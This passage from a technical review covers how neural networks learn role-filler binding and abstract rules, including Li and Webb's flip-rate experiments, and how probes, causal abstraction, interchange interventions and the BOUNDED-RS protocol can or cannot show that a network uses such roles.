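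Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, added a relational bottleneck to the transformer. Ordinary attention computes

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and v(xⱼ) is the value computed from the item there. The Abstractor's *relational cross-attention* computes

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

where sⱼ is a learned vector that identifies item j, for instance by its position, without describing it. Yang and colleagues based their account of Llama's abstraction heads on this operation.

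The Abstractor uses separate encodings for the two sides of a comparison, which lets it represent relations such as "greater than". The standard CoRelNet uses the same encoding for both sides, which helps it recognize sameness but prevents it from learning such an order at all. To learn to sort ten objects, the Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer. Training first on a different ordering of the objects also helped the Abstractor learn the new one faster, but did not help the transformer.

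Most problems depend on content as well as relations, so Altabaa and colleagues added the Abstractor alongside an ordinary encoder for mathematics problems such as expanding polynomials. The combination beat a transformer with about as many parameters on all five types of problem. The version that improved most used an item's content to help choose its symbol, which weakens the separation between symbol and content.

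Webb and colleagues write in their review that the separation built into the memory network guarantees that its controller uses abstract representations. This makes the network reliable, but it also means that learning contributed little to its filler invariance. The controller learned which roles to record and when. The network is therefore good evidence that filler invariance helps with new fillers, but it provides little evidence that training alone can produce that invariance.

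In 2020, Webb and his co-authors believed that binding of this kind rarely emerges from limited training unless it is built into the architecture. They mentioned a study by Catherine Chen and others in which networks with an undivided memory generalised to new fillers after training on a dense enough sample of possible items.

### More varied data, more abstract codes

Li and Webb tested the effect of the data directly by training networks from scratch on the identity-rule task. Each prompt had one complete example and two further items, such as "ga ti ga wo fe". Their main model was a 12-layer transformer with the same design as the smallest GPT-2. It developed three abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but not the other two kinds of head.

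The model seems to apply the rule by rotating the vector at the final position. For example, this vector might store "wo", the A item, along one direction and "fe", the B item, along another, with the output step reading only the second direction. For ABB, the model would leave the vector unchanged and answer "fe". For ABA, it would rotate the vector by a quarter turn, so that "wo" lies along the direction that the output step reads. Probes trained on one rule and tested on the other fit this account. They tracked which item was A in the first five layers, and which item was the answer from layer 7. This evidence is observational, so it is weaker than the patching evidence for the abstraction heads.

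To measure how abstract a network's code was, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. This gave two *role vectors* for each layer, e_A and e_B. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation h at the third item to

h′ = h − e_A + e_B

in every layer at once. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires, such as "fe" instead of "wo". As with the Llama heads, the vectors could represent either a variable or a label for the whole rule. A high flip rate still means that one fixed change works for many different tokens.

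| What varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Training examples | Near 0% with 200, 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules, 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 98% with none, near 0% with all |

With 200 examples, the networks memorised the training set and failed on new prompts, so a low flip rate is unsurprising. The ten rules were five-item patterns such as ABCBA, so the prompts were longer as well as more varied. The vocabulary result is more informative because the networks with 100 tokens did solve new prompts. With a small vocabulary, though, a network can solve new prompts without learning a general rule. There are about 11 million possible prompts with 50 tokens, compared with over 120 billion with 500. The training set included two million of those 11 million,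 so a new prompt closely resembles many familiar ones.

Two other studies also suggest that the variety of the data affects what a transformer learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that more varied distances to a trigger token can lead a transformer to learn an induction head instead of a shortcut. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that whether transformers memorise or generalise depends on how many different processes generated their data and how long they trained.

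### The same score from a different mechanism

The last row of the table concerns *role-token bias*, the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. The networks scored near 100% on ordinary test prompts at every level of bias, while the flip rate fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on those prompts alone would therefore not have revealed the change in mechanism.

Reversing the roles at test time exposed the difference. For example, if "ga" and "li" were always A in training, and "ti" and "na" always B, the reversed prompt "ti ga ti na li" follows ABA, so the answer is "na". A network that has learned that a triple ending in "ti" follows ABB will answer "li". Networks trained at full bias with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test. With larger vocabularies, networks passed it at every level of bias, perhaps because learning to compare items is easier than memorising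 thousands of roles.

A network could still pass the reversed test with a shortcut, by choosing whichever of the last two items belongs to the same group as the third item. In "ti ga ti na li", "ti" and "na" are both from the old B group, so this shortcut also gives "na", without comparing the two occurrences of "ti". The shortcut would fail on a prompt such as "ga li ga ti na", because neither of the last two items is from the same group as "ga".

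The exact flip rates also deserve some caution. Unbiased networks had a flip rate of 98% in the bias experiment, which appears to have used 100 tokens, but the flip rate with 100 tokens in the vocabulary experiment was 5%. The bias experiment used five million training prompts instead of two million, and the timing of the measurement may also matter, because the flip rate can rise abruptly during training.

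Li and Webb generally measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. These networks first learned a statistical solution that worked on new prompts and only later replaced it with a more abstract one.

The size of the network affected this sequence. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the abstract code took about 6.5 times as long to appear. A two-layer transformer with under 1% as many parameters took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network was too small for the statistical solution. If so, architecture can affect which mechanism a network learns first, even when the data are the same.

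### Removing attention

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might favour symbols, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. One variant had separate MLP weights for each position. Another used the same vector as query, key and value, which removes the distinction between where a head attends and what it copies. Both had a flip rate of 100%. A third variant replaced the dot products in attention with scores from a small MLP and had a flip rate of about 90% on average.

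Finally, they trained an MLP with no attention. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. Like the transformer, it failed on reversed roles when the vocabulary was small and the bias was high, and succeeded when the vocabulary had 10,000 tokens. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

This result is surprising, given Marcus's argument and the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that conventionally trained MLPs fail on unseen symbols. But the proof concerns symbols that are absent from training, and Li and Webb don't report withholding any tokens. Their MLP may have learned a good vector for every token before it was tested on the new combinations. The memory network passed a harder test in this respect, because the test images were absent from its training.

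How the input represents each item also matters. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) finds that a network with a separate input unit for each item can't extend an identity rule to new items, but a network that represents items with overlapping codes can do so partly. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), MLPs did generalise on one of the tasks covered by the proof.

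The design of Li and Webb's MLP also helped somewhat. It uses the same embedding for a token in every position, and uses those embeddings again to score the possible answers. Marcus's networks, by contrast, had to learn separately what "1" meant at each position. The experiment shows that attention isn't necessary for a high flip rate on this task, but it doesn't show how much the shared embeddings contribute.

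It's also unclear how the MLP solves the task. It has no separate vector for each position, so the researchers had to add the role vectors to its whole hidden state. A flip therefore doesn't show which part of that state encodes the rule.

### Binding without attention

A second task required networks to link entities to attributes. The tokens were arbitrary, but with words in their place, the correct answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" would be "tall". Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair", which resemble the binding identifiers in pretrained models. They estimated these vectors from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The transformer and the MLP both had flip rates of 100%.

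The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary. It fell to 44% when every token was always an entity or always an attribute. That drop needs a different explanation from the one in the identity-rule task, because knowing that "Bob" is always an entity doesn't reveal which attribute is his. If the researchers also tested these networks with the roles reversed, the networks may have struggled because an entity appeared where they had seen only attributes, as Kim and Linzen's networks struggled with "hedgehog".

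These are small networks, each trained on one artificial task, and the mechanism they learned for identity rules matches only the first stage of the mechanism in Llama3-70B. Li and Webb suspect that the later stages require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this.

### Must symbols be innate?

Li and Webb's results count against the claim that a network can acquire filler-invariant representations only if its designers build in a special mechanism for them. Whether symbols are innate in people is a different question, because the answer also depends on what human experience is like.

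Li and Webb's training data come from a program that picks a rule and fills its variables with random tokens, which makes roles and fillers independent in the data. The networks still had to discover this independence, and those whose data had too little variety at first did not. But the data supplied a structure that designers of earlier networks had built into the architecture. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point about the text and code that language models learn from. These models can show how a learner picks up symbolic structure from a culture that already has it, but not how people created that structure.

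Children also learn from much less data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person encounters roughly 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for a large language model. Models trained on human-sized amounts of text are much less capable, and those trained on video from a child's point of view don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. A classicist can reasonably argue that people need some innate help to learn as much as they do from so little data.

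The architecture can help without supplying ready-made symbols. The memory network started with separate streams and a way of comparing items, then learned what to write in its keys. Webb and colleagues note in their review that the brain also seems to have partly separate systems for abstract structure and concrete things, though nobody knows how it binds the two.

They also simulate children learning to count. Children learn to produce sets of one, two, three and four objects slowly, then progress much faster from about five. The memory network showed the same pattern, while a transformer took roughly as long to learn each new number. This fits the idea of an innate separation, but a similar learning curve in one task is weak evidence that children's brains work this way.

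That children need only a few examples in experiments doesn't show that the ability is innate either, because they already have years of experience. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network also needed only a few examples after enough practice. The failed replications with infants further weaken the case that the ability is innate.

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what ensures that minds are systematic. Varied experience is now a plausible answer, but systematicity would then depend on what a learner encounters. Words change roles less freely in ordinary language than in Li and Webb's unbiased data, since some nouns are nearly always subjects and others nearly always objects. Researchers could train networks on as much language as a child encounters, control how freely words change roles, and compare ordinary architectures with ones that have a relational bottleneck. If only the bottleneck networks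 learned to use familiar words in new roles, the case for an innate separation of roles from fillers would be much stronger.

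## What probes and interventions can establish

That comparison would require a reliable way to tell whether a network uses a role separately from its fillers. Researchers usually rely on a probe that reads the role or an intervention that changes it, but either can give a positive result for a network that doesn't use the role.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can sometimes read a role from a network's activations simply because the network hasn't lost any information about its input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, as long as it computes with exact numbers. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify the subject of a sentence even before training, and a powerful probe could learn to identify it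 although the network has learned nothing.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this problem. Researchers give each word a random label, such as 1 for "cats" and 0 for "dogs", and keep it the same in every sentence. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising words. If the probe scores 95% on grammatical roles and 93% on random labels, memorisation could explain most of its success. If it scores only 60% on random labels, the activations probably make the role easy to read. Testing a probe on held-out fillers, as Yang and colleagues did, guards against the same problem, because a probe can't have memorised tokens it never saw.

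Neither check shows that the network uses the role. Cao and Wang (2026) illustrate this in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* with modified T5 models, in which an encoder reads a sentence and a decoder writes the output. They reduced the attention that brings information from the encoder to the decoder to a quarter of its strength. The encoder's activations still contained the roles, but the decoder had much less access to them.

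### Matching a network to a symbolic program

To test whether a network uses a role, researchers have to change the role inside the network and predict what will happen. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such predictions justify saying that a network carries out a particular program. The program has to give the same answers as the network, including when researchers change a variable in the program and the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for research on how networks work internally.

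The matching part is rarely a single unit, so Atticus Geiger and others introduced *distributed alignment search* to find it. The search has six steps, which can be illustrated with the sentence "After Mary and John arrived at the market, John handed some apples to", which should continue with "Mary".

1. The researchers write a symbolic program. Here, a variable P records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the program answers with the other name.
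2. They choose a layer and a token position, and rotate the activation there. The first few numbers of the rotated vector are the candidate for P.
3. They run the network on two sentences, the *base* and the *source*. In the base, they replace the candidate numbers with those from the source, undo the rotation and let the network finish. This is an *interchange*.
4. They make the same replacement in the program, which gives the answer the network should produce.
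5. They train the rotation on many pairs of sentences so that the network agrees with the program as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. On new pairs, they measure how often the two agree. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Suppose that the source is "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna gave the ball to". The repeated name is second in the base and first in the source. After the interchange, the program has the base's names but the source's value of P, so it answers "John". A network that ignored the change would still say "Mary", and one that had received the source's answer would say "Paul". If the candidate is a single direction v of length 1, the interchange computes

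h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

where v · h measures how far an activation extends along v.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used this method on GPT-2, which completes 96% of such sentences correctly. One direction in the residual stream after the ninth of its 12 layers gave an interchange accuracy of 70%. When they searched each attention head in that layer separately, they found nothing. Even the two most important heads together scored under 20%, so the heads seem to carry P jointly. Patching one head at a time can miss a variable like this.

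*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the method as "what-then-where" because researchers choose a program first and then look for it in the network. A high score favors that program only over alternatives that predict different answers. In Yang and colleagues' task, a program with a variable for A or B and a program with a label for the whole rule would make the same predictions, so they could score equally well.

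### The dormant pathway

An interchange can also produce the right answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so only the third does the copying.

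If the base is 1 and the source is 5, replacing the third unit turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. The interchange can also be made along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source extends 4/√2 further along v than the base does, so this interchange adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit still holds 1, because the interchange uses the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, which affects the output.

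A transformer's MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on what follows. Makelov and colleagues searched for P in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that disappeared. A value above 100% means that the preference was reversed on average.

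| What they patched | Preference lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer had far more effect than the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

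Wu and colleagues dispute that the first result is an illusion, because they regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A model can lose about half its preference for the right name and still give the same answer, as when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the partial effect matters, because several components often contribute to the same task and three like this one would change the answer. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who required a high interchange accuracy would not have concluded that this MLP layer holds P.

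Wu and colleagues also argue that a good direction can have a disconnected part, because real inputs can produce activations that vary along dimensions later layers ignore. They apply the check to the third unit of the copying network. Removing the disconnected part changes the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an interchange along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, this calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, the interchange gives 5. The supposedly illusory direction, treated the same way, also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works, and the contrast in GPT-2 is better evidence that it does.

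Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. With one pair, the search can succeed by finding a direction that always returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones, as with any other learned model.

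### When the mapping does the work

Rotations are a restrictive kind of mapping, and the theory of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any program that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations, that every answer is reachable from some activation in each layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the program's steps in order.

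The name task shows why this happens. Each activation identifies its sentence, so a flexible mapping can put the names in one part of its output and the value of P in another, even if the network never separates them. After an interchange, the mapping has to turn the recombined parts back into an activation. Since some activation leads to each answer, the mapping can return one that makes the network output the right name, even though the mapping, not the network, carried out the program.

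Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used a reversible neural network as the mapping and tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Restricting the mapping to rotations restores some of the contrast. For the largest model, the rotation's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the flexible mapping's score was nearly perfect throughout. The researchers also trained a small network to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)" in that form, and tested it against both that program and the equivalent "b and (a or c)". With a rotation, the first program matched perfectly and the second scored about 75%. With the flexible mapping, both matched almost perfectly, so its scores didn't show which program the researchers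 had built in.

However, a rotation can miss a variable that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences do have non-linear codes, but according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no such variable was known in a pretrained large language model. Grant and colleagues encountered the same problem in one version of their counting task.

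Testing on held-out fillers is useful even when the mapping is flexible. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the same names could occur in the training and test sentences, and the flexible mapping succeeded even on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. When they used separate sets of names, the mapping failed on the random model but still matched the trained model perfectly. The earlier success on the random model had apparently depended on familiar names. This was only one task and one model size, but it is a good reason to test any claim about roles on new fillers.

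### Linear mappings can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Parasite Features*, that linear mappings can also create variables that a network doesn't use. They tested a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "the woman next to the counter" with "are".

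A simple example shows how a mapping can make a network appear to follow this rule. Suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the network produces a plural verb when the second number is positive. Both nouns are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Let the mapping keep the first number and replace the second with the second minus the first. "Man" then becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −2). If we replace the first number for "man" with the one for "woman", we get (1, 0), and undoing the mapping gives (1, 1). The second number is now positive, so the network produces "are". This happens because the mapping connects two directions that are unrelated in the network.

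In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear change to just two of the rotated numbers was enough to make this interchange work. Testing on held-out nouns might not reveal the mistake, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" may also separate "uncle" from "aunt".

The same kind of mapping found a more believable variable in Llama 3.1 8B, for carrying a one in addition. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91, with a carry. After an interchange with 18 + 11, which has no carry, the model should answer 81, and it often did. But ablating the two dimensions the mapping found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as ablating two random ones. Language models can sometimes compensate for ablations, so this isn't conclusive, but it strongly suggests that the model adds without using this variable.

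Sutter and colleagues proved that linear mappings can produce such *parasite features* whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar proof covers rotations under stricter conditions. The risk is greatest when researchers train a mapping to produce the answers they predict. Feng and Steinhardt took their binding identifiers from average activations, and McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation to a network's activations rather than to its answers after an edit. Both methods make a spurious pathway less likely, though neither rules one out.

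### Four verdicts

Cao and Wang combine these checks in a protocol called BOUNDED-RS, which fixes in advance how much evidence each claim requires. They made 96 sets of sentences, each with seven matched items. If the original meaning is that brisk Freya helps careful Kira, a set could look like this:

| Item | What changes | Example of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy source | Nothing; a simple active sentence | Brisk Freya helps careful Kira |
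| Hard target | Only the construction, for example to a passive | The same |
| New agent | Who helps | Nora helps Kira |
| New theme | Who receives help | Freya helps Omar |
| Role swap | Who fills which role | Kira helps Freya |
| New fillers | Both names | Nora helps Omar |
| Modifier swap | Which adjective goes with which name | Careful Freya helps brisk Kira |

In some sets, the hard target has the same construction as the source. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical form that identifies the agent and the theme. Cao and Wang trained T5-small on 64 sets and tested it on the other 32, which included passives with relative clauses, a combination that was not in the training sets. The model translated all the held-out sentences correctly.

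The protocol then requires several kinds of evidence about the role signal. A readout must recover the signal more reliably than surface features would allow. Transferring it between matched items should change the output as predicted, removing it should selectively damage the output, and inserting it from the easy source should help with the hard target. Cao and Wang compare each effect with the strongest of several controls, such as transferring the wrong role or a shuffled signal. They also reject effects that depend on unnatural activations or that appear in the average but not on the items where the explanation predicts them.

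A signal can receive one of four verdicts. *Unsupported* means the evidence for the signal is weak or unstable. *Present-only* means the signal is readable but there is too little evidence that the network uses it. *Causal-use* requires a readable signal and interventions that beat their controls. *Undetermined* covers incomplete or conflicting evidence.

Role-filler binding in the normally trained T5-small was judged causal-use, with five different random starts. In one set, the transfer had an effect of 0.512, compared with 0.181 for the strongest control, and the difference of 0.331 exceeded the required 0.245. Across all sets, the difference averaged 0.337. The verdict was the same for the larger T5-base. On sentences from an existing benchmark, the verdict for T5-small was causal-use in two runs and undetermined in a third.

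Cao and Wang found no support for a rival explanation based on more distributed geometric structure. None of the 36 candidate structures they tried passed, but they could not validate their detectors for these structures in trained models. The result therefore excludes those candidates but not every mechanism of that kind.

They also tested the protocol on 41 cases where they knew whether a signal had a causal role. The signal had none in 34 of them.

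| Rule for concluding that a network uses a signal | Wrong in the 34 cases without a causal role |
|---|---|
| The signal is readable | 13 |
| An intervention changes the output | 7 |
| The full protocol | 1 |

The full protocol also correctly identified all seven cases in which the signal had a causal role. It gave no verdict in six cases where the signal had no causal role, so some of its advantage comes from abstaining.

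The protocol is weakest at distinguishing a signal that is merely readable from one the network uses. It was tested on separate networks in which the signal should have been present-only, meaning readable but unused. In the binding experiments, it gave the correct verdict for one of two such networks and classified the other as causal-use. In the geometry experiments, it was correct for one of three. The models are also small, and the sentences come from templates, so the result may not carry over to large language models or ordinary text. A verdict of causal-use also doesn't measure how much the role signal changes from one filler to another.

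### Controls for a claim of filler invariance

A convincing claim that a network represents and uses a role in the same way for all fillers should pass these controls:

- **New fillers.** Researchers fit the probe or mapping on some fillers and test it on others that have little in common with them.
- **Random labels and random weights.** The same probe does much worse on a control task, and the same mapping fails on an untrained network.
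- **A distinctive prediction.** The interchange should produce an answer that differs from both original answers and from what a label for the whole rule would produce.
- **Matched interventions.** Transferring the role has a larger effect than transferring the wrong role, a shuffled signal or a random direction of the same length.
- **Removal.** Deleting the role signal damages the behaviour that depends on it more than deleting a random signal does, and leaves other abilities mostly intact.
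- **Withheld pairs.** If the claim is that the network builds its code from reusable parts, an equation fitted without certain role-filler pairs should still predict their vectors.
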